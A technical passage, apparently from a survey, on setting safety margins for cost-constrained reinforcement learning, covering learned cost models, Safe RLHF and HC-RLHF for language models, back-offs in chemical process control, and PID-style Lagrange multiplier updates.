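where B is the amount by which the critic underestimates cost. An engineer can estimate B by occasionally running the current policy for complete episodes and subtracting the critic's estimate from the measured average. Both have to be on the same scale, since critics usually predict discounted cost. Lim and Yoo left this term out and warn that including it could make training more conservative. They suggest trying critics that predict the whole distribution of cost. Where the simulator reports the true cost of each step, it is simpler to control the sampled cost and leave the critic out of the limit check.

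### Learned cost models

Sometimes nobody can write down the cost function. People can judge that one drive was more dangerous than another, or that a drive was unacceptable, but they cannot say how many units of cost to assign it. A network trained on such judgments then supplies the cost, so every batch average estimates the network's cost instead of the true one. The Bernstein margin shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows, so if a policy's true expected cost is 30 but its learned expected cost is 24, the algorithm will eventually classify the policy, with high confidence, as meeting a limit of 25.

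The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people judge episode A to be worse than episode B depends only on the difference between their costs:

P(A worse than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(C_B − C_A)).

Training on comparisons mainly teaches the network to rank episodes correctly. Learned costs of 0, 10 and 20 rank three episodes in the same order as true costs of 0, 10 and 200, but they average 10 instead of 70. True costs often have a long tail because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit more.

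*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* measures the resulting bias. On the goal task, where the limit was 20, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a true cost of 27.0 when trained on a standard learned cost and 20.7 when trained on the true cost function. The corresponding results were 41.9 and 36.2 on the push task, where the limit was 35, and 50.8 and 38.3 on the button task, where the limit was 40. With the learned cost, the true cost exceeded the limit by 20% to 35% depending on the task, so a margin measured on one task would not carry over to another.

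The same paper tests lowering the training limit on the goal task from 20 to 18, 15 and 10. This reduced the true cost, but the policies had a worse trade-off between return and cost than those trained with a corrected cost model. The correction changes the loss so that the network must place unacceptable episodes at least a set distance above the limit, which stretches the upper tail. The corrected model gave a true cost of 18.5 and a return of 23.4, compared with a return of 24.3 for the uncorrected model, which broke the limit. Setting the distance too large made the policies overcautious.

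The corrected model also needed fresh labels. When it learned only from episodes collected before policy training, the true cost was 22.7, still above the limit. The cost fell to 18.5 when people also labelled some of the new policy's episodes and the algorithm adjusted the distance until the predicted share of unacceptable episodes matched the labelled share. The bias depends on what the policy does, so an estimate of B from old data can become too small during training.

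*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) expresses its limit as a probability, so an operator can understand it without knowing the scale of any cost. A network learns from accept-or-reject labels to predict the probability that an episode is acceptable, and the constraint requires the average prediction to be at least 0.9. The operator still has to allow for error in the network's predictions. If the network overestimates the share of acceptable episodes by four percentage points, the operator has to require 0.94 to get 0.90.

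### Cost thresholds for language models

Fine-tuning a language model with a cost limit is the same problem with short episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response. A reward model scores how helpful the response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Both models learn from human comparisons, so both sampling error and model bias matter.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a language model on human judgments.) Their cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as harmful or harmless, which fixes the meaning of zero: positive scores are for harmful responses and negative scores for harmless ones. They wanted every response to score at most zero, but found this too hard to enforce, so they constrained the average score and added an offset:

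average cost + offset ≤ 0.

The offset is a margin subtracted from b = 0. It was 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two, so the training limit fell from 0 to −3.

Human raters found 53.1% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, and 2.5% of the final model's. In human comparisons, helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model. So a lower limit did not prevent large gains in helpfulness. But the later rounds also used new attack prompts, new human labels and retrained cost models. Dai and colleagues did not run those rounds with the offset at zero, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the offset.

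An offset of 3 also doesn't by itself limit the share of harmful responses. Because these scores can be negative, Markov's inequality doesn't apply, and very harmless responses can cancel out harmful ones. If 20% of responses score +5 and the rest score −5, the average is −3. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation".

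### A pessimistic bound in place of a fixed offset

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, compute the margin from the spread of the cost scores. Their method, HC-RLHF, requires

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ,

where τ is the cost limit. After training, a separate test on fresh prompts decides whether to release the model. K is built from Student's t bounds, because cost scores have no natural maximum to use as R:

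K = 4·t_B/√B + 2·t_n/√n.

Here B is the number of responses per update, n is the number of prompts reserved for the test, and t_B and t_n are about 1.28 at the 90% confidence they chose. With their 128 responses per update and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.50. If the scores have a standard deviation of 6, the margin is about 3, the same as the fixed offset in Safe RLHF.

The factors 4 and 2 compensate for selection during training. An algorithm that tries many policies and keeps those with low estimated costs will tend to keep some whose estimates were low by luck, so a bound valid for one policy chosen in advance is too narrow. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors by experiment. The final test needs a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations because it evaluates a single model on data not used in training.

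One experiment compared Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF on a model with 3 billion parameters, at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. On held-out prompts, Safe RLHF met the first three limits and missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each result comes from a single training run. In another experiment, with a smaller model and a limit of 0, all 30 runs produced a model that met the limit. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would be just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but the runs resampled the same data, so they may not be independent.

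A GPT-4 model also compared responses from the two methods on 100 new prompts:

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The more cautious constraint produced more helpful responses, which is odd because a tighter limit can't raise the best achievable reward. The gain may be due to HC-RLHF also replacing the PPO training of the original Safe RLHF with a simpler policy-gradient method. The difference in harmlessness is smaller and, with 100 prompts, is only borderline evidence for either model.

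The high-confidence guarantee applies to the learned cost, so it does not correct the cost model's bias. In Safe RLHF, the cost models for the second and third rounds gave about 15% of test responses the wrong harmful-or-harmless label. HC-RLHF drops these labels and trains its cost model on comparisons alone. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so a limit of zero need not match the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. An operator who wants the guarantee to apply to that boundary has to calibrate the scores against human labels first.

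A small language-model test in the preference paper suggests that the bias matters in practice. Safe RLHF and the corrected cost model produced policies with almost the same average cost score (−2.97 and −3.03), but an independent AI judge gave them harmlessness win rates of 76.5% and 82.1%, respectively.

### Pessimism about the share of bad responses

Two methods from 2026 constrain more than the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of cost scores with a reference model's. For every score, the share of the new model's responses above it should be no larger than the reference model's share. If 4% of the reference model's responses score above zero, at most 4% of the new model's may do so, so harmless responses can't compensate for harmful ones. The limit therefore depends on how safe the reference model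 is.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a chance constraint to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. For each example of a safe response, they measure how much the fine-tuning has increased the model's loss, meaning how much less likely the model has become to give that response. At most 5% of the examples may have an increase above 0.1. Because a yes-or-no count gives no gradient, they replace it with a smooth upper bound. With their settings, the bound amounts to requiring

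average of max(increase, 0) ≤ 0.005,

which is Markov's inequality again, since 0.005/0.1 = 5%.

Each update estimates this average from a small batch, so Entesari and Fazlyab propose a buffer ρ that lowers the allowed share from 5% to 5% − ρ. A buffer of two percentage points would reduce the allowed average increase from 0.005 to 0.003. We can't compute ρ directly from the Bernstein formula, because the formula needs a bound R and the loss on a single example can rise without limit. An engineer could cap each increase at some large value to get R, but the cap would hide the severe failures that the buffer is meant to guard against. The alternative is to choose ρ by hand and adjust it after measuring how many examples exceed 0.1.

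## Tuning the margin against the measured violation rate

A margin computed from estimation error keeps the average cost under b, but an operator with a requirement on single episodes also needs to know how often an episode's cost exceeds b. An engineer with a simulator can train a policy with some margin, run it for many new episodes, measure the share with a cost above b, adjust the margin based on that share, and retrain.

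### The loop with invented numbers

Suppose that b is 25 and the target violation rate is 5%. Three training runs give these invented results:

| Margin | Training limit | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 45% |
| 5 | 20 | 15% |
| 8 | 17 | 6% |

After two runs, the violation rate has fallen by 6 percentage points per unit of margin, so a straight line through the results reaches 5% at a margin of 6.7. But the rate can't go below zero, so its curve usually flattens as it falls. The engineer therefore tries a margin of 8, which gives a rate of 6%. A margin of 6.7 would probably have left the rate near 9%.

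Between margins of 5 and 8, the violation rate fell by only 3 percentage points per unit of margin. Extending that line to 5% gives 8.3 as the next margin, and a line through the logarithms of the rates gives 8.6. Testing a slightly larger margin makes sense, because a result below 5% would mean that the margin that gives 5% lies between two tested values. For example, if a margin of 9 gave 4%, interpolating between 8 and 9 would give 8.5.

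These steps treat the measured rates as exact. With 100 test episodes per policy, the standard error is 3.6 points at a true rate of 15% and 2.4 points at 6%. The engineer could easily measure 12% and 8%, which makes the line shallow and gives a next margin of 10.3, or just as easily 18% and 4%, which gives 7.8. With 1,000 test episodes per policy, errors about as likely as these give margins between 8.1 and 8.7.

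Noise can also end the loop too early. A policy with a true violation rate of 6% has a 44% chance of a measured rate of 5% or less in 100 episodes, and about a 10% chance in 1,000. A loop that stops at the first passing result will tend to stop on one that passed by luck, so the chosen policy needs a final test on new episodes.

More test episodes don't remove the differences between training runs. If the violation rate has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, an average over three seeds has a standard error of 2.3 points. At a slope of 3 points per unit of margin, that is an error of about 0.8 in the margin, so choosing carefully between 8.3 and 8.6 gains little. Continuing training from the previous policy instead of starting again may help, because the two policies then share many behaviors that arose by chance.

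### Limits on the state at each moment

Chemical engineers have used this loop on simulated plants and call the margin a back-off. Their limits usually apply at every moment to a measured quantity, such as a temperature that must never exceed 420 K. A back-off of 5 K makes the controller aim for 415 K or less, and a batch counts as a violation if the temperature exceeds 420 K even once.

Lowering d works differently from a back-off. If the budget drops from 25 hazard steps to 20, the robot can cut those five steps anywhere in the episode. A back-off for the robot would enlarge every hazard circle by 10 cm during training but count violations only in the original circles. Near misses would then incur a cost, which they don't when only d is lowered.

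The back-off can also change over time. If a nitrate concentration averages 790 mg/L at some hour and its 99th percentile is 805, a back-off of 15 lowers the average to 785 and the 99th percentile to about 800. The back-off can be larger later in the batch, when the concentration is harder to predict.

### Root-finding after training

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, tune back-offs without retraining the controller's networks. One network predicts the future reward of an action, and another for each constraint predicts the worst value the constrained quantity will reach in the rest of the batch. At each step, the controller searches for the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted worst value, plus the back-off, is within the limit. A new back-off changes only this search, so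 testing it takes just 1,000 simulated batches.

With two constraints there are two back-offs, and raising one may affect how often the controller breaks the other limit. Pan and colleagues use Broyden's method, which estimates how strongly each back-off affects each violation rate and, after every test, changes those estimates just enough to match the latest result. With a single back-off, the method takes the same straight-line step as in the invented example.

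In their first case study, cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The controller sets the light and the nitrate supply every 20 hours for ten days, subject to limits on nitrate and on the ratio of pigment to biomass. Without back-offs, 82% of batches broke at least one limit. With back-offs tuned for a 1% violation rate, 1% of 400 test batches did, and the final pigment concentration fell by only 2%. The best operating point lies close to the nitrate limit, so small random variations often push the process over it, and a small margin prevents most of these violations.

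Back-offs caused a much larger loss in their second plant, a reactor that gives off heat. The target was looser, at 10%, and back-offs reduced the violation rate from 44% to 9%, but output fell by 22%. As with the cost limits in the robot tasks, the strictness of the target is a poor predictor of the loss.

### Searching with retraining

*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) includes the back-offs in a penalty in the training objective, so each new setting requires more training. To limit the number of settings to try, the method first trains without back-offs and measures, for every constraint and time step, how far a high percentile of the constraint's value lies above its average. These distances become the initial back-offs, and the search then adjusts only one multiplier per constraint, which leaves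 two numbers to tune instead of 24.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard way to tune a few numbers when each trial takes a lot of computation. After each trial, it fits a smooth curve with error bars to all the results so far, then runs the next trial where the score might be best. The score is the squared distance between the target and a lower confidence bound on the share of compliant batches. Each policy starts from the previous one, and the search needed at most 13 iterations.

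Petsagkourakis and colleagues also simulated the pigment plant. When the algorithm trained on the true equations, with a target violation rate of 1%, back-offs reduced the rate from 49% to 0%, and the final pigment concentration fell by 2%. When it trained on a statistical model fitted to eight batches, with a target of 5%, the violation rate fell from 76% to 3% and the concentration fell by 11%.

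Both policies were safer than the target because the search used a confidence bound. Showing with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of batches break a limit requires that at most 2 of 1,000 simulated batches do so. Some of the lost product is therefore due to uncertainty about the rate, and simulating more batches would reduce that part.

Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, apply Bayesian optimisation to a process in which microalgae produce lutein, a yellow pigment. They fit a statistical model to 32 simulated batches, train the controller on the model, and test it on the equations used to simulate the batches. Their target is a 0.1% probability of violation, divided equally among three constraints. For each constraint, Cantelli's inequality requires a back-off of 55 standard deviations, while 3.4 would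 be enough if the variation were normal. The optimisation therefore searches for multipliers between 0 and 1 to scale the back-offs down.

None of the 500 test batches broke a limit, but a policy with a true violation rate of 0.5%, five times the target, would also pass such a test about 8% of the time. Mowbray and colleagues compare the controller with a fixed plan computed from the average plant, which broke a limit in 93–95% of batches. The controller scored 8–9% lower than the plan on the plant's objective. Because the comparison doesn't include the same controller without back-offs, some of the improvement in safety may come from the controller's ability to react during a batch rather than from the back-offs.

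Their search also penalized missing the target only weakly. It multiplied each policy's reward by exp(−U), where U is the squared distance between the target and the bound on the share of compliant batches. If the target is 99.9% and the bound is 90%, U is about 0.01, which lowers the score by only 1%. The search could therefore have chosen a policy with slightly more reward and far more violations. Multiplying U by a large constant would fix this, though they warn that it makes the search harder.

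| Simulated plant | Target | Violations without back-offs | Violations with back-offs | Product or score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue pigment, Q-learning | 1% | 82% | 1% | 2% |
| Heat-releasing reactor, Q-learning | 10% | 44% | 9% | 22% |
| Blue pigment, known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | 2% |
| Blue pigment, fitted model | 5% | 76% | 3% | 11% |
| Lutein, fitted model | 0.1% | 93–95% (fixed plan) | 0% | 8–9% |

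These results show that a margin can be tuned to its target in about a dozen trials using the measured violation rate. But the sizes of the losses don't carry over to robots with a cost budget. In the plants, most of the variation comes from uncertain physical parameters and the starting mixture, which the controller can't change. In the hazard tasks, each new margin also changes the spread of episode costs that it has to cover.

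### Changing the limit without retraining

The loop requires much less training if the network takes the cost limit as an input. The engineer trains it once, then measures the violation rate at requested limits of 25, 20 and 17. Differences between training seeds no longer affect the comparison, because all the measurements come from the same network. The procedure depends on how closely the realised cost follows the requested limit, and two papers from 2026 measure this for policies trained entirely on logged data.

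Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a diffusion model, which produces a plan by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. At each stage, the model predicts once with the requested limit and once without it, then amplifies the difference that the limit makes. A separate network pushes the plan towards higher reward. Because high reward often comes with high cost in the logs, Chen and colleagues train this network with a large penalty on plans that incur any cost in their first few steps, which the robot carries out before it plans again.

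On four tasks, a single trained model kept its average cost below each of three limits (10, 20 and 30), and its reward increased as the limit rose. The model also adjusted when the limit changed from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode.

Their full test covers 38 tasks at a limit of 10. The average cost was within the limit on 36 of them, but often well below it. It was between 8 and 10 on 13 tasks and below 2 on nine. On the two tasks that exceeded the limit, it was 27 and 46. If a policy already has a cost of 1 when the requested limit is 10, lowering the request to 8 may have no effect.

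In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) give the policy a budget that changes as it acts. They train a critic to estimate the smallest future cost achievable after each action. They then draw a new random budget for each example and train the policy only on logged actions whose estimated cost fits within it. One logged step can serve as an example for many budgets, so a single policy learns to act under all of them.

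When outcomes are random, the new budget is the smallest future cost from the new state plus the remaining slack. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and an action has a smallest expected future cost of 4, which leaves a slack of 6. The budget rises to 13 if the robot is unlucky and lands where the smallest future cost is 7, and falls to 7 if it is lucky and lands where that cost is 1. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this rule keeps the expected discounted cost within the original limit if the critic is exact. But single episodes can still exceed the limit because the budget grows after bad luck, so an operator with a 5% requirement still has to measure the violation rate and tune the requested limit.

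The table shows the realised cost as a share of the limit, averaged over three limits per task. Brahmanage and Kumar took the imitation results from the benchmark's published figures.

| Tasks | Brahmanage and Kumar's policy | Constrained Decision Transformer | Imitation of compliant episodes, retrained for each limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 57% | 106% | 75% |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 67% | 104% | 82% |
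| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 81% | 80% | 58% |

The single policy also had a higher average reward than the retrained imitators in all three groups, so using one network for every limit doesn't have to reduce performance. But its realised cost was well below the request. If a particular robot's average cost were 57% of the request at every limit, a request of 25 would give an average of about 14, and an average of 25 would need a request of about 44. The best margin for a requirement on average cost would then be negative.

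The results also varied widely around these averages. On the Point robot's button task, the average cost was 79% of the limit, but the standard deviation was 210% of the limit, so some results must have been far above the limit.

Low limits seem to be met least reliably. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Brahmanage and Kumar tested limits of 20, 40 and 80, and the average cost of the Constrained Decision Transformer was close to the limit. When Chen and colleagues tested the same method at a limit of 10, its average cost was about 3.7 times the limit. That is roughly what would happen if the network's cost were the same at every requested limit. However, the two groups trained their networks separately, and a few tasks with the Car robot dominate the average. On PointGoal1, the cost was 1.1 times the limit in both papers. Before tuning a margin this way, an engineer should therefore check that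 lowering the requested limit lowers the cost on their own task, within the range of limits they need.

### Adjusting the margin during training

The loop can also run inside a single training run, with an update like the one for the Lagrange multiplier:

κ ← max(0, κ + η_κ · (v − v*)),

where v is the recent violation rate, v* is the target and η_κ is a step size. With η_κ = 10, a rate of 15% and a target of 5%, the margin grows by 1.

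Updating the margin takes many more episodes than updating λ. If the true violation rate is 5%, an estimate from a batch of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 5 points, so a single batch is almost useless. Averaging over 50 batches reduces the error to 0.7 points but takes a million steps, during which the policy keeps changing. A run of 35 million steps therefore allows 35 margin updates.

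The margin κ also has to change more slowly than λ. The policy responds to a higher κ only after λ has risen. If κ keeps growing during that delay, it will overshoot and make the policy too cautious until κ comes back down. Random exploration can also raise the violation rate during training above that of the deployed policy. A margin found during training is a good starting value, but the engineer should still test the final policy with exploration switched off.

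A fixed schedule avoids relying on noisy measurements of the violation rate. Pan and colleagues begin training on the pigment plant with a negative back-off of 500 mg/L, which raises the nitrate limit from 800 to 1,300 mg/L. The back-off shrinks by 0.5% per iteration and is almost zero after 2,000 iterations, so the controller can explore freely at first and learn the real limit gradually. But because the schedule doesn't depend on the violation rate, tests after training are still needed to find the positive back-off that meets the target.

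### What each approach takes

For a Safety-Gymnasium task, trying five margins with three seeds each takes 15 training runs. Spoor and colleagues needed 23 core-hours per run, so 15 runs would take 345 core-hours, or between five and six hours on a 64-core machine. Testing a policy for 1,000 episodes adds less than 3% to the number of steps used to train it, so there is little reason to run fewer test episodes.

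The process-control searches need less computation because a batch of pigment has only 12 decisions. Each full training by Petsagkourakis and colleagues takes at most 200,000 batches, or 2.4 million decisions. Even 19 full trainings (one without back-offs, five to start the search and 13 more) would take about 46 million decisions, not much more than the 35 million steps in one run on a robot task. For a single cost limit, Bayesian optimisation has little advantage over drawing a smooth curve through the results by eye. It becomes more useful with three or four constraints, when a grid of margins would need hundreds of runs.

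A policy that takes the limit as an input is the better choice if the required limit will change often or if several operators need different limits. Brahmanage and Kumar's method trains in a few minutes on one graphics card, compared with two to three hours for the other methods they ran. The diffusion model is slower to use, at about two decisions per second. Testing it for 1,000 episodes would take five and a half days if it replanned at every step and ran one episode at a time.

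Without a simulator, the loop is much harder to run, even if there are enough logs to train a policy. Measuring a 5% violation rate to within about 1.5 percentage points takes about 200 episodes on the real system for each margin tested, and about ten of those episodes will be violations even when the margin is right. That may be acceptable if a violation means a scratched wheel, but if it could injure someone, the engineer has to start with a large margin and reduce it only as evidence from safe operation accumulates.

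## Keeping training stable under a tighter limit

A tuned margin works best when the cost settles near the limit during training. In many runs the cost keeps swinging above and below the limit instead, and lowering the limit moves the swings down without necessarily making them smaller. The engineer then has to widen the margin to cover the swings or change the training method to reduce them.

### Why the cost oscillates

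The basic update adds η(J_C − d) to the multiplier λ after every batch. Control engineers call this integral control, because the correction depends on the running total of past errors. λ grows for as long as the cost is above d, so the penalty is strongest just as the cost falls back to d, and it pushes the cost well below the limit. As the two oscillate, λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues show this pattern in a run on the Doggo robot's button task.

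Building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, they describe the motion with an equation. Let x stand for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the negative of its return, and g(x) for J_C − d. With small steps, training follows ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg, where a dot means the rate of change and α is the multiplier's learning rate. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

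ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of equation. The last term acts as the spring, pulling the cost towards d. The friction (damping) is A, which comes from the curvature of return and cost.

Suppose that one parameter x controls how boldly the robot drives, that the expected cost equals x, and that the return curve bends downward at a constant rate h. The equation becomes ẍ + hẋ + α(x − d) = 0. If the cost is rising by 1 per update when it crosses d, and damping is negligible, it swings 1/√α above and below d. With α = 0.01, it swings 10 each way, and a full cycle takes 63 updates. Lowering d from 25 to 20 lowers the centre of the swing by the same amount but adds no damping, because h and α stay the same.

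Real costs are rarely linear in x. A tighter limit usually needs a larger λ, which gives the term λ∇²g more weight. If cost rises faster and faster as the robot gets bolder, the larger λ adds damping, but if cost levels off, it removes damping and the swings may grow. Whether a tighter limit stabilizes training therefore depends on the task.

A lower limit also makes the multiplier slower to recover after it has grown too large. Cost can't be negative, so λ can fall by at most ηd per update. With η = 0.035 and a robot that stands still, λ takes 10 updates to fall from 10 to 2 if d = 25, but 46 updates if d = 5. If d = 0, λ can never fall. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) replaced the usual Safety Gym limit of 25 with 0, and the Lagrangian baselines no longer reached a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

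### What a margin does to a swinging cost

If the expected cost follows a sine wave of amplitude s around d, and b = d + κ, then the share of training iterations in which it exceeds b is arccos(κ/s)/π, for κ up to s.

| Margin κ | Iterations above b, swing of 10 | Iterations above b, swing of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 42% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 0% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

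With a swing of 10, the first 5 units of margin cut the violation rate by 17 percentage points and the next 5 cut it by 33, because a sine wave spends much of its time near its peaks. A margin that covers only part of the swing is therefore less effective per unit than one that covers all of it. Halving the swing makes a margin of 5 as effective as a margin of 10 was before. Where the frontier loses 0.6 units of return per unit of cost, as in part of the invented sweep, the smaller margin keeps 3 more units of return.

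The shares in the table refer to the true expected cost, while logged batch averages also contain sampling noise. With a standard error of 6.7, as in the earlier example of 20 episodes per batch, about 16% of logged averages would exceed b even with a swing of 10 and a margin of 10. The shares count iterations, not episodes, so they aren't violation rates.

### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues reduce the swings by adding two terms to the multiplier:

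λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Δ is the current excess, J_C − d, and I is the running total of past excesses, which never goes below zero. D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The example below reuses the batch costs from the first table of updates and adds a fourth. It uses a limit of 25, K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.035 and K_D = 0.1.

| Average cost | Integral part | Proportional part | Derivative part | λ |
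|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.70 | +1.00 | 0 | 2.70 |
| 33 | 1.98 | +0.40 | 0 | 2.38 |
| 21 | 1.84 | −0.20 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 24 | 1.81 | −0.05 | +0.30 | 2.06 |

In the second batch, λ already falls because the cost is falling, even though the integral part is still growing. In the fourth batch, the derivative part raises λ while the cost is still under the limit.

In the spring equation, the proportional term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, where β is the term's strength. This matrix can increase friction but never reduce it. The derivative term can respond before a violation occurs, but it is riskier because it weakens the existing friction, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. The integral term is still needed because without it, λ would be zero whenever the cost equals d, and there would be a penalty only while the cost stayed above the limit.

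Another problem is that a large λ scales up the cost gradient, so the policy takes bigger steps. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. Reward then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), so the weights always add up to 1. This rescaling matters more under a tight limit, which needs a larger λ. It also means that once λ is high, raising it further has little effect on the weights. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increases the weight on cost from 50% to 67%, but raising it from 9 to 10 increases the weight only from 90% to 91%.

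In their 2020 experiments on the Doggo button task, the basic update made cost and return oscillate, and a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Tightening the limit from 200 to 50 did not remove the oscillations under the basic update, although the plots show only individual runs. On the Doggo goal task with a limit of 50, raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillations, as the spring equation predicts, but it lowered the return. The button task suggests a reason. With K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost kept jumping between its extremes, which left the policy little chance to learn from reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high.

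The gains are hard to copy from one codebase to another. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional signal heavily, keeping 95% of the old value at each update, and divided costs by ten. The gains, like λ, have to grow with the size of the rewards, unless the algorithm also scales the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. If the gains are far too low, the limit barely affects the cost, as in the PID runs on PointGoal1.

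### Newer multiplier updates

Two papers from 2026 report how much of training their methods spend above the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Its algorithm treats noise and changes in the policy as a single disturbance, estimates it from recent costs, and corrects λ for it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents SDLA, which drops the running total and computes λ afresh from each batch.

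| Task (base algorithm) | Basic update | PID | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, push (PPO) | 68% | 62% | 42% (ADRC) |
| Racecar, goal (PPO) | 81% | 72% | 47% (ADRC) |
| Car, push (TRPO) | 55% | 45% | 29% (ADRC) |
| Racecar, goal (TRPO) | 64% | 49% | 34% (ADRC) |
| Racecar, goal (TD3) | 75% | 73% | 71% (ADRC) |
| Ant, speed limit (PPO) | 39% | – | 7% (SDLA) |
| Walker2d, speed limit (PPO) | 42% | – | 13% (SDLA) |

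ADRC helped least on the goal task with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Even ADRC's best result in the table leaves the cost above the limit for 29% of training. Zhang and colleagues also tested the final policies on the Swimmer speed task. With PPO, the violation rate was 14% with ADRC and 28% with PID, but ADRC also had a lower average cost (16.8 against 22.4), so part of the gain resembles the effect of a wider margin. With TRPO, PPO's predecessor, switching from PID to ADRC reduced the violation rate from 38% to 12% and raised the return, while the average cost fell only from 21.3 to 19.0.

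SDLA sets

λ = β(c + m − d),

kept between 0 and 10, where β is a gain. Here c is the average cost of the batch, and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the cost penalty. If all episodes have the same cost c, this becomes λ = β(2c − d). With their β of 0.1 and a limit of 25, the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at a cost of 25. Past violations leave no trace in λ, so nothing keeps pushing after the cost has come down.

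The drawback is that the final cost depends on the task. In the same simplified case, a task that needs λ = 1 settles at a cost of 17.5, and one that needs λ = 4 settles at 32.5, above the limit. Accordingly, the theory of Yu and colleagues bounds the remaining violation but does not rule it out. A margin also has less effect than usual. Lowering d by 5 lowers the final cost by less than 2.5, because the more cautious policy needs a larger λ.

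One of their ablations comes close to testing a margin. It removes the adaptive part of SDLA and compares a version centred on the limit, d, with one centred on d/2.

| Method, limit of 25 | Ant: average cost | Ant: logged updates above limit | Swimmer: average cost | Swimmer: logged updates above limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on d | 51.4 | 53% | 28.8 | 78% |
| Centred on d/2 | 25.5 | 25% | 23.7 | 74% |
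| SDLA | 19.7 | 7% | 20.4 | 27% |

On Swimmer, the lower centre brought the average cost under the limit but hardly changed how often training exceeded it. SDLA cut that share to about a third without reducing average return. On Ant, the lower centre helped much more. The version centred on d/2 also had twice SDLA's gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a margin. Still, the Swimmer result suggests that tightening alone can leave most of the instability.

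Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, also start the penalty before cost reaches the limit. Their penalty is equivalent to a multiplier of 1/(τ × distance below the limit), capped at τ. With τ = 2, the multiplier is 0.05 at a distance of 10 and 0.5 at a distance of 1. Training settles slightly below the limit, at a distance of 1/(τλ), where λ is the multiplier the task needs. Tightening the limit shrinks this margin because the task then needs a larger λ.

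The reported results are average costs, not violation rates. On four speed-limit tasks, the new method's average cost was 3% to 6% below the limit. TRPO with a basic multiplier exceeded the limit on three of the four, and its cost varied far more between runs. On HalfCheetah, with a limit of 450, its average cost was 515 ± 294, compared with 432 ± 16 for the new method. The new method also had a higher average return on all four tasks, but it adds an exploration bonus near the limit, so the early penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

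### Learning rates and caps

Ji and colleagues warn in their documentation that a high multiplier learning rate causes excessive oscillation, whereas Stooke and colleagues found that it made the cost steadier. Both can be true if the warning refers to oscillation in λ. In the fast run on the button task, λ oscillated widely while the cost stayed steady.

No single learning rate for the multiplier suits every task. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) tuned the rate separately for most of their ten tasks, with final values from 0.002 to 0.12. Their update uses the relative excess, (J_C − d)/d, so changing the limit d also changes how fast the multiplier responds. An excess of 5 counts as 0.2 when d = 25 and as 0.5 when d = 10. With this update, dividing the learning rate by 2.5 keeps the response the same when d is lowered from 25 to 10.

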